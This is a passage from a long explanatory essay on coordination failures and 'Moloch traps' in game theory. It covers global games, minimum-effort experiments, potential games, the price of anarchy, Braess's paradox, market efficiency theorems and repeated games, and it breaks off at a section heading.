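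Risk dominance depends on details that the Pareto comparison ignores. Hunting the stag would be risk-dominant if the stag were worth more than 6 to each hunter, or if a hunter who went after it alone received more than 2 in compensation. In Osborne's second arms race, refraining and arming both have an expected payoff of 1.5 if the other side is equally likely to do either, so neither is risk-dominant. For the depositors, the comparison favors withdrawing. A depositor who thought that every number of withdrawals from zero to nine was equally likely would expect about $52 from waiting and about $89 from withdrawing.

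But it isn't clear why anyone should start from even odds. Harsanyi and Selten, who developed the idea of risk dominance, didn't think it should always determine which equilibrium is chosen. Their 1988 general theory gives priority to the equilibrium that is better for everyone, as Crawford notes, so it selects the stag. We need a further argument to predict that the hunters will go after hare.

### How slight uncertainty can remove the better equilibrium

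*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) studies "global games", in which the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possibilities and each player observes them with a private error. It proves that in games with two players and two actions, as the errors shrink to zero, players who repeatedly rule out dominated strategies must end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

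Suppose that the value of a hare, h, varies from day to day, and that each hunter has a slightly inaccurate estimate of it. The other payoffs are as before: 4 each if both hunt stag, and nothing for hunting it alone. On a day when h is above 4, hare is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. On a day when h is below 0 (say the hares are diseased), stag is. In between, there would be two equilibria if both hunters knew h exactly. With private errors, the reasoning goes like this:

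1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare.
2. A hunter whose estimate is exactly 4 thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be above 4 as below it. The other will therefore hunt hare with a probability of at least 1/2, which makes the stag worth at most 2. Hare is worth about 4, so it is clearly better, and it is still better for a hunter whose estimate is slightly below 4.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so the estimate above which they hunt hare is lower than 4. The same argument applies at the new cutoff, and at every later one, as long as hare is worth more than 2.
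4. Starting from the other end, a hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag. At that cutoff, the stag is worth at least 2, so this cutoff moves up until it also reaches 2.

In the end, a hunter goes after hare if the estimate is above 2 and stag if it is below 2. When a hare is worth 3, as in the original table, both hunt hare.

This takes surprisingly little uncertainty. Suppose no estimate is off by more than 0.001. If a hare is worth 3, both hunters know that they would do better with the stag, and both know that the other knows. But a hunter whose estimate is 3 can't rule out that the other's is 3.002. A hunter whose estimate is 3.002 can't rule out that the other's is 3.004, and so on. After 500 such steps the estimate reaches 4, where hare is best whatever the other hunter does. The hunters lack common knowledge that they would do better with the stag, which would require each to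 know it, to know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In the original stag hunt, only the some-equilibrium reading of a Moloch trap was true. With slight private errors, there is no longer an equilibrium in which the hunters hunt stag when a hare is worth 3, even though they still could and both would gain. When a hare is worth between 0 and 2, however, the same uncertainty removes the bad equilibrium and leaves the good one.

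The result rests on several assumptions. *Global Games* (Oyama 2024) sets out a standard version in which the unknown value varies continuously and the errors are bounded and independent of it. The range of possible values must also be wide enough. If everyone knew that a hare could never be worth more than 3.9, the first step of the argument would fail, and hunting stag every day would be an equilibrium. The uncertainty must be private too, because an accurate public announcement of h would bring both equilibria back. Finally, the hunters must follow a very long chain of reasoning, or learn to behave as if they had.

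According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result in 2003 to games with many players and many actions, provided that the actions are strategic complements. Suppose n hunters are needed and the stag escapes if even one of them goes after a hare. At the cutoff, a hunter's estimate is equally likely to hold any rank among the n. The chance that all the others have lower estimates, and therefore hunt stag, is 1/n, so hunting stag is worth 4/n on average. With two hunters the cutoff is 2, as before. With ten it is only 0.4, so they will give up the stag for a hare worth just over a tenth as much.

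Economists still use this method to predict which equilibrium an economy will reach. *Coordinating business cycles* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) applies it to a model in which firms want to coordinate how much they produce because returns are increasing and demand for one firm's goods depends on the other firms.

### The minimum-effort experiments

The best-known evidence on what people do in such games comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their subjects, undergraduates at Texas A&M University, played a version of the stag hunt with seven levels of effort. Each person chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and then learned the lowest number that anybody in the group had chosen. The payoff in dollars was 0.60, plus 0.20 times the group's lowest number, minus 0.10 times the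 person's own. For three of the seven levels, this gives:

| Own effort | Lowest effort is 7 | Lowest effort is 4 | Lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | | | $0.70 |

Every outcome in which all players choose the same number is an equilibrium. A player who chooses a lower number than the rest saves 10 cents a step but loses 20 cents a step, and one who chooses a higher number pays 10 cents a step and gains nothing. Everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7, where they earn $1.30 a round, to the one at 1, where they earn $0.70. Unlike in Cooper and John's smooth case, the best equilibrium is efficient, because no outcome pays anyone more than $1.30.

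Crawford summarises the results of the main treatments:

| Treatment | Group | Cost of a unit of effort | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 to 16 people | $0.10 | Widely spread at first; 72% of subjects reached 1 within ten rounds |
| B | The same people | None | 84% began at 7; 96% were there by the fifth round |
| A′ | The same people | $0.10 | 84% reached 1 within five rounds |
| C, changing partners | Pairs | $0.10 | No clear trend |
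| C, fixed partners | Pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached 7 within seven rounds |

Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because nearly everybody chose 7 in treatment B, where effort was free. That treatment also had bad equilibria. If everyone chose 1, nobody could raise the minimum alone, and they would each earn $0.80 instead of $2.00. Hardly anyone ended up choosing 1, presumably because choosing 7 could never reduce their earnings. So a proof that a game has a Pareto-dominated equilibrium is weak evidence that people will get stuck in one.

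Having just seen each other choose 7 didn't help the same people when effort became costly again. Within five rounds, most were at 1.

Group size had a large effect even though everybody faced the same payoff table. If the only choices are 7 and 1, a person who picks 7 gets $1.30 if all the others do too and $0.10 otherwise, while picking 1 guarantees $0.70. Picking 7 therefore has an expected payoff at least as high as picking 1 only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is at least 1/2. In a pair, the other person has to be at least 50% likely to pick 7, but in a group of 15 who choose independently, each of the other 14 has to be about 95% likely to.

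Risk dominance gives a similar answer. In a pair, 7 and 1 each pay an average of $0.70 if the other player is equally likely to choose either, so risk dominance favours neither. In a group of 15, someone who considers every possible number of others choosing 7 equally likely expects $0.18 from 7 and $0.70 from 1. This fits the collapse of the large groups and the absence of a trend among changing pairs. These subjects knew the payoffs exactly and were unsure only about each other, so the experiment isn't quite a test of the global-games theorem. Other experiments have tested the theory more directly, and *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* describes the experimental support for the theory's predictions as strong.

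Fixed pairs did much better than changing ones, probably because each person could influence what the other did next. If your partner chooses 1 and you choose 7, you earn $0.60 less that round than if you had matched them. But once your partner follows you to 7, you earn $0.60 more each round than if you had both stayed at 1. In a group of 15, nobody can lead like this, because one person choosing 7 doesn't raise the minimum.

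Crawford attributes the collapse of the large groups to learning from experience. In his simplified version, people choose either low or high effort. Low effort always gives a payoff of 1, while high effort gives 2 if everyone in the group chooses it and 0 otherwise. If people meet in random pairs and more than half of them start with high effort, high effort has the higher average payoff and spreads until everyone chooses it. If they play as one large group, a single person choosing low effort reduces everyone else's payoff to 0, and they soon learn to choose low effort too.

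If this is right, large groups should do better when one person can't spoil the result for the rest. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil also ran games, usually with nine people, in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort and on how close each person was to it. Crawford reports that, with three minor exceptions, every group converged completely within five or ten rounds on the equilibrium set by its own first median. These groups stayed roughly where they happened to start, whereas large groups in the minimum game fell to the lowest effort wherever they started.

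Groups can also reach the best equilibrium. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned the right to play a median game. In the standard payoff table for that game, every payoff above $1.20 requires a median of 7. Anyone who pays more than $1.20 for a place must therefore expect a median of 7, and the others can infer this from the price. Bidders raised the price to levels that only the best equilibrium could repay, and the winners then reached that equilibrium. In a later experiment with real work, groups counted and sorted coins for a bonus that depended on the errors of their worst member. They did badly at first, but about 80% coordinated successfully when they repeated the task.

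The laboratory evidence therefore shows that people do get stuck in equilibria they all dislike, most reliably when the group is large, one person can spoil the result and effort is costly. If any of these conditions changes, the same people may do well.

### Are Moloch traps potential games?

*Moloch games*, a post that proposes to identify Moloch traps with potential games, takes a different approach to explaining where a group ends up. It looks for the goal that the group as a whole acts as if it were pursuing, which may differ from what its members want.

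The mathematics comes from a 1996 paper by Monderer and Shapley. A game is a potential game if there is a single function φ over outcomes such that, for every player i, any two actions a and b of that player, and any actions s of the others,

u_i(a, s) − u_i(b, s) = φ(a, s) − φ(b, s),

where u_i is the player's payoff. Whenever one player switches, φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. (In a weaker, ordinal version, the two only have to change in the same direction.)

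The post's example is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 2 for defecting against a cooperator, who gets −1. If φ is set to 0 at mutual defection, it is −1 when only one player cooperates, because switching to cooperation lowers that player's payoff from 0 to −1. It is −2 at mutual cooperation, because the second player's switch lowers their own payoff from 2 to 1.

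The post mistakenly gives −3 for mutual cooperation. That is the right value for the card game, which has different payoffs. The argument still holds, because mutual cooperation has the lowest potential either way.

Potential functions help predict behaviour. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010), which the post recommends, restates Monderer and Shapley's result that a potential game has the same equilibria as a game in which every player's payoff is the potential φ. With finitely many outcomes, φ has a highest value, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone at the outcome where φ is highest. So there is always an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If players take turns switching to strategies that are better for themselves, φ rises with each switch, so they must eventually stop.

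On Alexander's lake, φ rises by 299 each time an owner disconnects a filter, while the lake's total profit falls by $700. This fits the idea of a system that moves steadily in a direction its members dislike fairly well.

In the stag hunt, the potential φ is 0 when both players hunt hare, −3 when only one does, and −2 when both hunt stag, so it is higher at the hare equilibrium. In symmetric games with two players and two actions, the equilibrium with the highest potential is always the risk-dominant one, if there is one, because the difference in φ between the two equilibria equals the difference between what a player loses by unilaterally leaving each one. But hunters who start with the stag will stay with it, because a switch by either one alone would lower φ. One reader of the post was therefore confused by its description of a Moloch that controls all the players at once, since such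 a controller would move them straight to the equilibrium with the higher potential.

However, the proposal is too broad as a definition of a trap. The post's examples of Moloch games include coordination games. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if they keep to the same side and 0 otherwise, φ can be their common payoff, which is highest exactly when both drivers are best off. In the battle of the sexes, another of the examples, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Both of the equilibria in which they go out together are efficient.

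The author replied to the objection that players need not dislike where such a game leads them. He or she argued that the more fundamental question is what "society wants", meaning where the incentives lead, and that the reason to ask it is that the answer diverges from what is good for individuals. The author added that economists already understand that people can reach Pareto-inefficient outcomes, and that Alexander's essay contributes the idea of a system that optimises for something. The objector agreed that both questions are useful but wanted to keep the name for cases in which their answers diverge.

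The author's question is a reasonable one, but no extra condition on φ alone could turn the answer into a definition of a trap. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* divides every game into three parts, one of which it calls nonstrategic. This is the part of a player's payoff that depends only on what the others do. It has no effect on anyone's best reply, and so none on φ, but it does affect which outcomes people prefer. Take the post's prisoner's dilemma and give each player a bonus of 3 whenever the other one defects:

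| Outcome | Original payoffs | Payoffs with the bonus | φ in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −2 |
| Only Row cooperates | −1, 2 | 2, 2 | −1 |
| Only Column cooperates | 2, −1 | 2, 2 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |

Defecting is still dominant and still gains each player exactly 1. The two games have the same potential and the same equilibrium, but that equilibrium is a trap in the first game and the best possible outcome for both players in the second.

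The definition also leaves out some real traps. Suppose two neighbours each get 1 if they leave each other alone. If only one picks a fight, that one gets 3 and the other gets −2. If both fight, they play matching pennies, where each chooses heads or tails, and Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, while Column wins 1 from Row if they don't. Fighting is always better than staying out, because 3 is more than 1 and even losing at matching pennies is better than −2. In the only equilibrium, both fight, choose heads or tails at random and average 0, though they would get 1 each if neither fought. This game has no potential, even in the ordinal sense. Once both are fighting, whoever is losing can gain by switching coins, and these switches lead through four outcomes back to the first, so φ would have to rise at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

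## How often equilibria are inefficient, and by how much

When players choose from a continuous range of actions, equilibria are usually inefficient. Cooper and John found this for economies in which everyone chooses a level of effort, and the same reasoning applies far more generally.

Take two herders who share a pasture. Each chooses what fraction of its capacity to use, x₁ and x₂, and each unit of use is worth less as the total rises. The first herder's payoff is

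u₁ = x₁(1 − x₁ − x₂),

and the second's has the same form. The first herder does best by using half of what the second leaves, (1 − x₂)/2. In equilibrium, both use 1/3 and get 1/9, or about 0.1111.

If one herder cuts back by 0.01, that herder's payoff falls by 0.0001 and the other's rises by 0.0033. If both cut back by 0.01, each gains about 0.0031. As in Cooper and John's argument, a small step away from a herder's own best choice barely lowers that herder's payoff, while the other herder gains in proportion to the size of the step.

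For n players who each choose one number, let a_ij be the effect on player i's payoff of a small increase in player j's action. In an equilibrium where nobody is at the limit of their range, every a_ii is zero, because otherwise player i could gain by moving a little. If the players change their actions by small amounts d₁, …, dₙ, player i's payoff changes by about

a_i1 d₁ + a_i2 d₂ + … + a_in dₙ.

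If the matrix of these effects is invertible, we can choose any gains and solve for the changes that produce them. In particular, some small joint change gives every player the same gain. For the two herders, the matrix has 0 on the diagonal and −1/3 elsewhere, and the solution is for both to cut back.

The matrix is not invertible if nobody's action affects anybody else, and it can also fail to be invertible when the side effects cancel out. Suppose that when any one of three people does slightly more of something, one of the other two loses a dollar and the other gains it. No small joint change can benefit all three, because their gains and losses always add up to zero. But if one of the gains were only 99 cents, the matrix would be invertible and all three could benefit.

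Dubey (1983; journal version 1986) proved in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* that such exceptions are rare. Almost all games with smooth payoffs have finitely many equilibria, and in these games an equilibrium can be efficient only if at least one player is at a corner of their range of options, such as 0 or 1 for a player choosing a number from 0 to 1. "Almost all" here means that an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can give these properties to any game that lacks them, and that games with these properties keep them under any small enough change.

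The result describes what is typical in the space of all smooth games, and the games we care about may not be typical of that space. Dubey pointed out in an earlier version, *Finiteness and Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1978), that the space is in some sense too big, and that what is typical in it may not be typical of a narrower class.

### Corners and finite games

Efficient equilibria can be quite robust when they lie at corners of the strategy space. Dubey gives an example by Rogawski, which we can picture as two people sharing an office. Ann sets the heating and Bob sets the lighting, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each has an ideal combination of heating and lighting, and their loss is the square of the distance between that ideal and the actual settings.

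Suppose Ann's ideal is heating at 0.2 and lighting at 0.4, while Bob's is 0.6 and 0.8. Ann sets the heating to 0.2 and Bob sets the lighting to 0.8, so each loses 0.16. If they compromised on 0.4 and 0.6, each would lose only 0.08. If they agreed exactly about the heating, the equilibrium would be efficient, because Bob would get everything he wanted. Even the slightest disagreement about the heating would make it inefficient.

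In summer, however, both want the office cooler than it is with the heating off. Ann leaves the heating at 0 and Bob chooses the lighting he likes. No other outcome is better for Bob, so this equilibrium is efficient, and it stays efficient if their tastes change a little.

When players choose from a finite list of actions and may randomise, choosing one action with certainty counts as a corner. The theorem therefore covers the equilibrium of the stag hunt in which both hunters randomise, but not the ones in which both hunt stag or both hunt hare. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma either, although Dubey mentions that game as the standard illustration of the conflict between equilibrium and efficiency. Mutual defection is inefficient because of the game's particular payoffs.

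*Cooperation and self-interest* examines how often pure-strategy equilibria, in which no player randomises, are inefficient in finite games with random payoffs. The probability of inefficiency apparently rises with the number of actions, but stays below a limit that is less than 1.

We can calculate the share of inefficient equilibria in two-player games with random payoffs. If each player has two actions, only the diagonally opposite cell of the table can be better for both players than an equilibrium. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the higher of two random numbers, and a third random number exceeds it with probability 1/3, so the opposite cell is better for both with probability 1/9. With three actions each, about 20% of these equilibria are inefficient, and the share approaches 40% as the number of actions grows. Real payoffs aren't random, so this shows only that the generic result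 for smooth games does not carry over to finite games.

Some finite games look like tragedies of the commons but have efficient equilibria. In an example from *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, a chapter on strategic games, people decide whether to use a common resource. Anyone who stays away gets 0.1, and each of m users gets 1.1 − 0.1m. With nine users, each gets 0.2. A tenth would get 0.1, the same as for staying away, and so has no reason to join. If there are 20 people, the total payoff is 2.9 with nine users but would be 4.5 with five.

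Yet the equilibrium with nine users is efficient. If any of the nine stopped, their payoff would drop from 0.2 to 0.1, and if all nine continued, another user would lower their payoffs. *Pay or Play* (2013) proves a general version of this for games in which each player chooses between a fixed payoff and an option whose payoff depends on who else takes it. If no player is ever indifferent, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises is efficient compared with other outcomes in which nobody randomises.

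If the nine users drew lots every day for five places, each would average 0.38 instead of 0.2. So whether they are in a trap depends on whether we count taking turns as an available outcome.

### How the loss grows with the number of users

If we call every Pareto-dominated equilibrium a Moloch trap, almost every smooth game with side effects has one, unless its equilibria are at corners. The two herders would be in a trap because each gets 0.111 instead of 0.125. A useful definition therefore has to account for how much the players lose.

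In 1978, Dubey raised the question of how the inefficiency depends on the number of players. For the pasture, the answer is simple. With n herders, player i's payoff is

u_i = x_i(1 − X),

where X is the total use. Each herder's best reply is half of what the others leave, so in equilibrium each uses 1/(n + 1) and gets 1/(n + 1)². Their combined payoff is X(1 − X), which is highest when they use half of the pasture. If they share that half equally, each gets 1/(4n). In equilibrium, they therefore achieve a fraction 4n/(n + 1)² of what they could have:

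| Herders | Share of the pasture in use | Payoff each in equilibrium | Payoff each at half use | Fraction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.111 | 0.125 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

Two herders lose a ninth of the payoff they could have had, and a hundred herders lose nearly all of it. Both games satisfy the every-equilibrium claim, but the loss is disastrous only with a hundred herders.

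No level of use is dominant here, whereas going without a filter is dominant on Alexander's lake. If the other herders use nothing, a herder's best reply is to use half the pasture, but if they use 90% of it, the best reply is to use only 5%. A herder who expects the others to overuse the pasture therefore does better by using less of it. As in the optional prisoner's dilemma, the players can't avoid a bad outcome even though no action is dominant, but this game has only one equilibrium.

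The equilibrium is unique only if payoffs can become negative when X is above 1. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* instead sets those payoffs to zero, treating an overgrazed pasture as worthless. This adds equilibria in which everyone gets nothing. For example, if three herders each use half of the pasture, none of them can restore it by cutting back alone.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

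Computer scientists measure such losses by comparing the total in equilibrium with the best possible total. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) defines the price of anarchy as the ratio between the total in the worst equilibrium and the best possible total. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou first proposed this measure a decade earlier, as the "coordination ratio". The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. For costs, both ratios are at least 1, and a higher ratio means a greater loss.

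Suppose two drivers each choose one of two identical roads, and a trip takes as many hours as there are cars on the road. If they take different roads, each needs one hour. If each tosses a coin to choose, they end up on the same road half the time and need 1.5 hours on average. Both arrangements are equilibria, so the price of anarchy is 1.5 and the price of stability is 1.

The drivers probably wouldn't keep tossing coins. If one of them favoured the left road even slightly, the other would do best to always take the right. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) makes a broader criticism, describing equilibria in which players randomise over all their actions as deadlocks in congestion games like this one. A high price of anarchy may therefore come from an equilibrium that is unlikely to last.

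Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, give an example in which the price of anarchy is much higher than the price of stability. Suppose ten people need a connection, and those who use the same one split its cost equally. One connection costs $1 and another costs $10. If all ten use the $10 connection, each pays $1, and nobody gains by switching alone, because they would have to pay the full $1 for the other connection. It is also an equilibrium for all ten to share the $1 connection at 10 cents each. The price of anarchy is therefore 10, and the price of stability is 1.

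A price of anarchy of 1 means that every equilibrium is efficient, so there is no trap. A price of stability of 1 means that at least one equilibrium is efficient, so it is false that every equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than some other outcome would. But another example from Anshelevich and colleagues shows that a price of stability above 1 doesn't prove that claim.

Ten people can share a connection that costs $1.01. Each also has a private alternative, which costs the first person $1, the second 50 cents, the third 33 cents, and so on down to 10 cents for the tenth. If they all share, each pays 10.1 cents, so the tenth person leaves to save a tenth of a cent. The other nine then pay 11.2 cents each, and the ninth leaves for an alternative that costs 11.1 cents. This continues until everyone has a private connection, which is the only equilibrium. Together they pay $2.93 instead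 of $1.01.

The price of stability is about 2.9, meaning the group pays almost three times as much as it needs to, but the equilibrium is Pareto-efficient: no other arrangement of connections is better for someone and worse for nobody. The tenth person pays 10 cents and could never pay less, since even sharing with all the others costs 10.1 cents. Given that the tenth person won't share, the ninth can never pay less than 11.1 cents, and the same reasoning applies to each of the others in turn. If they can pay each other, the equilibrium is no longer efficient, because a fifth of a cent would be enough to get the tenth person to share, and all ten would be better off.

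Anshelevich and colleagues also prove that the price of stability can't be worse than this in any network with the same rule for sharing costs. With k users, it is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k, which is about 2.93 for ten. Their proof uses a potential function that always lies between the total cost and this sum times the total cost. If people start from the cheapest network and switch whenever it saves them money, each switch lowers the potential until they reach an equilibrium. The total cost there is therefore at most this sum times the cost of the cheapest network.

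In other kinds of finite games, equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient. *Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) describes a two-player game with two equilibria, whose payoffs are (1, 2) and (3, 1). Another outcome would give each player 100, so even the equilibrium with the higher total achieves only 2% of the best possible total. That outcome strictly Pareto-dominates both equilibria, though neither equilibrium dominates the other.

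### Pigou's two roads

A traffic example that the economist Arthur Pigou published in 1920 shows how total welfare can fall without everyone being worse off. Suppose 1,000 drivers are going from one town to another. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow one takes x/1,000 hours if x drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide road. In equilibrium, all the drivers, give or take one, use the narrow road, and everyone's trip takes an hour.

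If 500 drivers used each road, those on the narrow road would need only half an hour. The total would fall from 1,000 hours to 750, so the price of anarchy is 4/3. But the drivers on the wide road would still need an hour, the same as in equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto-dominated, but no way of dividing the drivers between the roads makes everybody's trip shorter.

If the wide road takes 61 minutes instead of 60, even the weaker claim fails. Everyone still takes the narrow road, but anyone who moved to the wide one would lose a minute. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto efficient, although splitting the drivers optimally between the two roads would still reduce total travel time by almost a quarter.

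As with the nine users, taking turns changes the answer. In the original example, drivers who alternated between the roads would average 45 minutes. A toll can achieve the same result without a schedule. If the toll on the narrow road equals the value of half an hour to a driver, and all 1,000 drivers share the revenue equally, everyone ends up as well off as with a free 45-minute trip.

*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) showed that the price of anarchy can reach 4/3, but no higher, in road networks where the travel time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. This limit holds however large or complicated the network is.

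The loss can be much greater if congestion sets in more suddenly. Suppose the travel time on the narrow road, in hours, is the tenth power of the fraction of drivers who use it. In equilibrium, everyone still takes that road and needs an hour. If 213 drivers took the wide road instead, they would still gain nothing, but the other 787 would need only about five and a half minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore about 3.5.

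### Braess's extra road

Dietrich Braess discovered a network in 1968 in which everyone does lose. Suppose 1,000 drivers can go from the start to the finish through either of two towns, North and South:

- Through North, the first road takes x/1,000 hours with x drivers on it, and the second always takes an hour.
- Through South, the first road always takes an hour, and the second takes x/1,000 hours.

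In equilibrium, 500 drivers take each route, and every trip takes 1.5 hours. Now suppose somebody builds a road from North to South that takes no time to travel. Drivers can take the first road to North, cross to South and take the second road from there, avoiding both one-hour roads. This is never slower than either old route, so all 1,000 drivers end up doing it. With all of them on both of the roads that get congested, every trip takes two hours. No driver can save time by switching back alone, because the old routes also take two hours.

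Each of the 1,000 drivers would save half an hour if they all ignored the new road. A new option can't harm someone who is deciding alone, because they can decline it. Each driver can decline the new road too, but can't make the others do so.

The first driver to cross by the new road takes one hour instead of 1.5. If a fraction y of the drivers cross and the rest split evenly between the old routes, crossing takes 1 + y hours and each old route takes 1.5 + y/2. Drivers who cross are better off than before the road opened as long as fewer than half of all drivers cross. Those who don't cross are worse off from the start, and crossing stays faster than the old routes until everyone has switched. This matches Alexander's description of a competition in which people who take a new opportunity prosper until everybody has taken it, at which point all are worse off.

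But the result depends on the number of drivers and the speed of the new road. With only 500 drivers, the old routes take 1.25 hours and the new one takes an hour even if everybody uses it, so the road benefits them all. With 1,000 drivers, slowing traffic on the new road so that crossing takes half an hour would bring everyone back to 1.5 hours, because nobody would gain by crossing. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows more generally that slowing roads in the right way can lower the worst-case ratio below 4/3.

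The price of anarchy in Braess's network is 2/1.5, or 4/3, the same as in Pigou's, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether everyone loses. A measure closer to Alexander's claim would be the largest gain that all players could have at once. This gain is half an hour in Braess's network and zero on Pigou's roads, unless the drivers take turns or pay each other. For a hundred herders, it is about 25 times what they get in equilibrium.

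### Why market competition need not be a trap

If side effects almost always make equilibria inefficient, we might expect the same of markets, where every purchase slightly affects the prices that other people pay. But according to the first welfare theorem, a competitive market equilibrium is Pareto-efficient under the following conditions:

- Nobody is large enough to influence prices, so everyone takes them as given.
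- There is a market for everything people care about, including protection against risks.
- Buyers and sellers know what they are trading.
- People affect each other only through prices.

The proof is short for an economy in which people trade a fixed stock of goods. Suppose that a different distribution of the same goods would make everyone better off. At market prices, each person's new bundle must cost more than they can afford, because otherwise they would have bought it. Together, the new bundles must then cost more than everyone's total wealth, which is the value of all the goods. But the bundles contain only those goods, so this is impossible. With production, the proof also relies on firms having already chosen their most profitable output.

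Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) explain in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that the many side effects people have on each other through market prices cancel out. If a new bakery lowers the price of bread by 10 cents and people buy 1,000 loaves, the other bakers lose $100 and their customers gain $100. Markets therefore resemble the three people who move dollars between each other, and are one of the rare exceptions to the generic result.

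The bakers may still feel trapped, since each would earn more if they all kept prices high. But once we count the customers, no alternative is better for everybody. Under these conditions, a cutthroat industry like the one on Alexander's list is not a Moloch trap for society as a whole, however unpleasant it is for the firms. (It may still be unfair. An economy in which one person owns almost everything can be efficient.)

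The lake and the pasture don't meet the conditions, because the farmers and herders harm each other directly and nobody charges them for it. The conditions also require everyone to take prices as given. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* shows that equilibria tend to be inefficient when there are finitely many traders and each can affect prices.

Greenwald and Stiglitz argue that the other conditions almost never hold either. When information is imperfect or some markets are missing, which they say is true of effectively all economies, effects on prices no longer cancel out. Taxes or subsidies could then almost always make everyone better off.

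One of their examples is a tax on alcohol when drivers have insurance. Suppose 1,000 identical drivers belong to a pool that pays for all their accidents and charges everyone the same premium. Each drink adds $2 to a driver's expected accident costs, but the insurer can't observe who drinks, so the driver pays only a thousandth of that. If x drinks a week are worth 5x − x²/2 dollars to a driver beyond their price, each driver has five a week. These are worth $12.50, but the premium is $10, so each driver is left with $2.50.

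Suppose the government taxes each drink by 10 cents and returns the revenue equally. Drivers cut back to an average of 4.9 drinks. They lose half a cent's worth of enjoyment, but their premium falls by 20 cents. With a tax of $2, they have three drinks and end up with $4.50 each. A tax of $5 would stop them from drinking and leave them with nothing, which is worse than no tax.

If the insurer could observe drinking, it could charge $2 a drink itself and there would be no trap. Greenwald and Stiglitz argue that their comparison is fair because it doesn't assume that information is free. Like the insurer, the government in the example doesn't know who drinks and then drives. It only has to tax a product that people buy openly.

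The problem persists in a large economy. When there are more people, each person's purchases change prices less, but each price change affects more people. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that the size of the price change multiplied by the number of people affected does not shrink to zero.

The Greenwald-Stiglitz result is more worrying for defenders of markets than Dubey's theorem, because it applies to markets in particular. But it shares that theorem's weakness of proving that an improvement exists without establishing how large it is. Greenwald and Stiglitz think each imperfection may be small, though the cumulative effect could be large. They mostly consider one imperfection at a time, and admit that the simple policy advice would disappear in a more general model. They also leave out the political process that would have to choose the taxes.

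## What repeated interaction does to inevitability

In the games so far, players could not respond to what the others had done. But Alexander's fish farmers share their lake month after month, so each can decide what to do next month based on what the others did this month. Nintil thought Alexander gave this too little weight, since people mostly deal with each other repeatedly.

Repetition can make cooperation an equilibrium even if defecting is dominant in every round. This depends a great deal on whether the players know when the game will end.

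### When everyone knows the last round

Suppose that all the farms' leases run out after twelve months. In month 12, nothing an owner does can affect the future, so going without a filter is dominant and everyone pollutes. In month 11, the owners know that everyone will pollute in month 12 whatever they do now, so they have no reason to filter then either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier month, so everyone pollutes from the start, and would even if the leases lasted a thousand months.

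Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, accept that constant defection is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed last round. But they add that anecdotes and experiments suggest people are likely to cooperate when there are many rounds.

Backward induction needs a game with only one equilibrium per round. The two firms described earlier each earn 1 if both choose low output, 3 if both choose medium and 4 if both choose high, but at high either could gain 1 by dropping to medium. If they meet exactly twice, they can agree to choose high the first time, then medium if both kept the agreement and low if either broke it. A firm that breaks it gains 1 in the first meeting and loses 2 in the second, so it will keep the agreement if it gives the second meeting at least half the weight of the first. The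 threat is credible because, if one firm chooses low, the other can do no better than low. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can't do this, because the last round has only one equilibrium and so can't depend on what they did in the first.

Slight doubts about the other player can also stop the unravelling. Take the original card game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose both players think there is a 5% chance that the other is a stickler, who cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for the rest of the game. With v rounds left, an ordinary player who defects gets at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, which adds up to v + 4. If that player imitates a stickler instead, the total is 3v against a real stickler and at least v − 1 against anyone else. The average is then at least

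0.05 × 3v + 0.95 × (v − 1) = 1.1v − 0.95,

which is more than v + 4 if at least 50 rounds are left. In a game of 1,000 rounds, there is therefore an equilibrium in which ordinary players cooperate for at least the first 950, even though there is a 90% chance that neither player is a stickler.

This is a simple case of a theorem that Fudenberg and Maskin prove for any outcome that all players prefer to a one-round equilibrium. They also show that doubts like these don't favour cooperation in particular. If there is even a tiny chance that a player is a suitable kind of stickler, a long two-player game can have nearly any outcome that an endless game allows.

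### When there is always a next round

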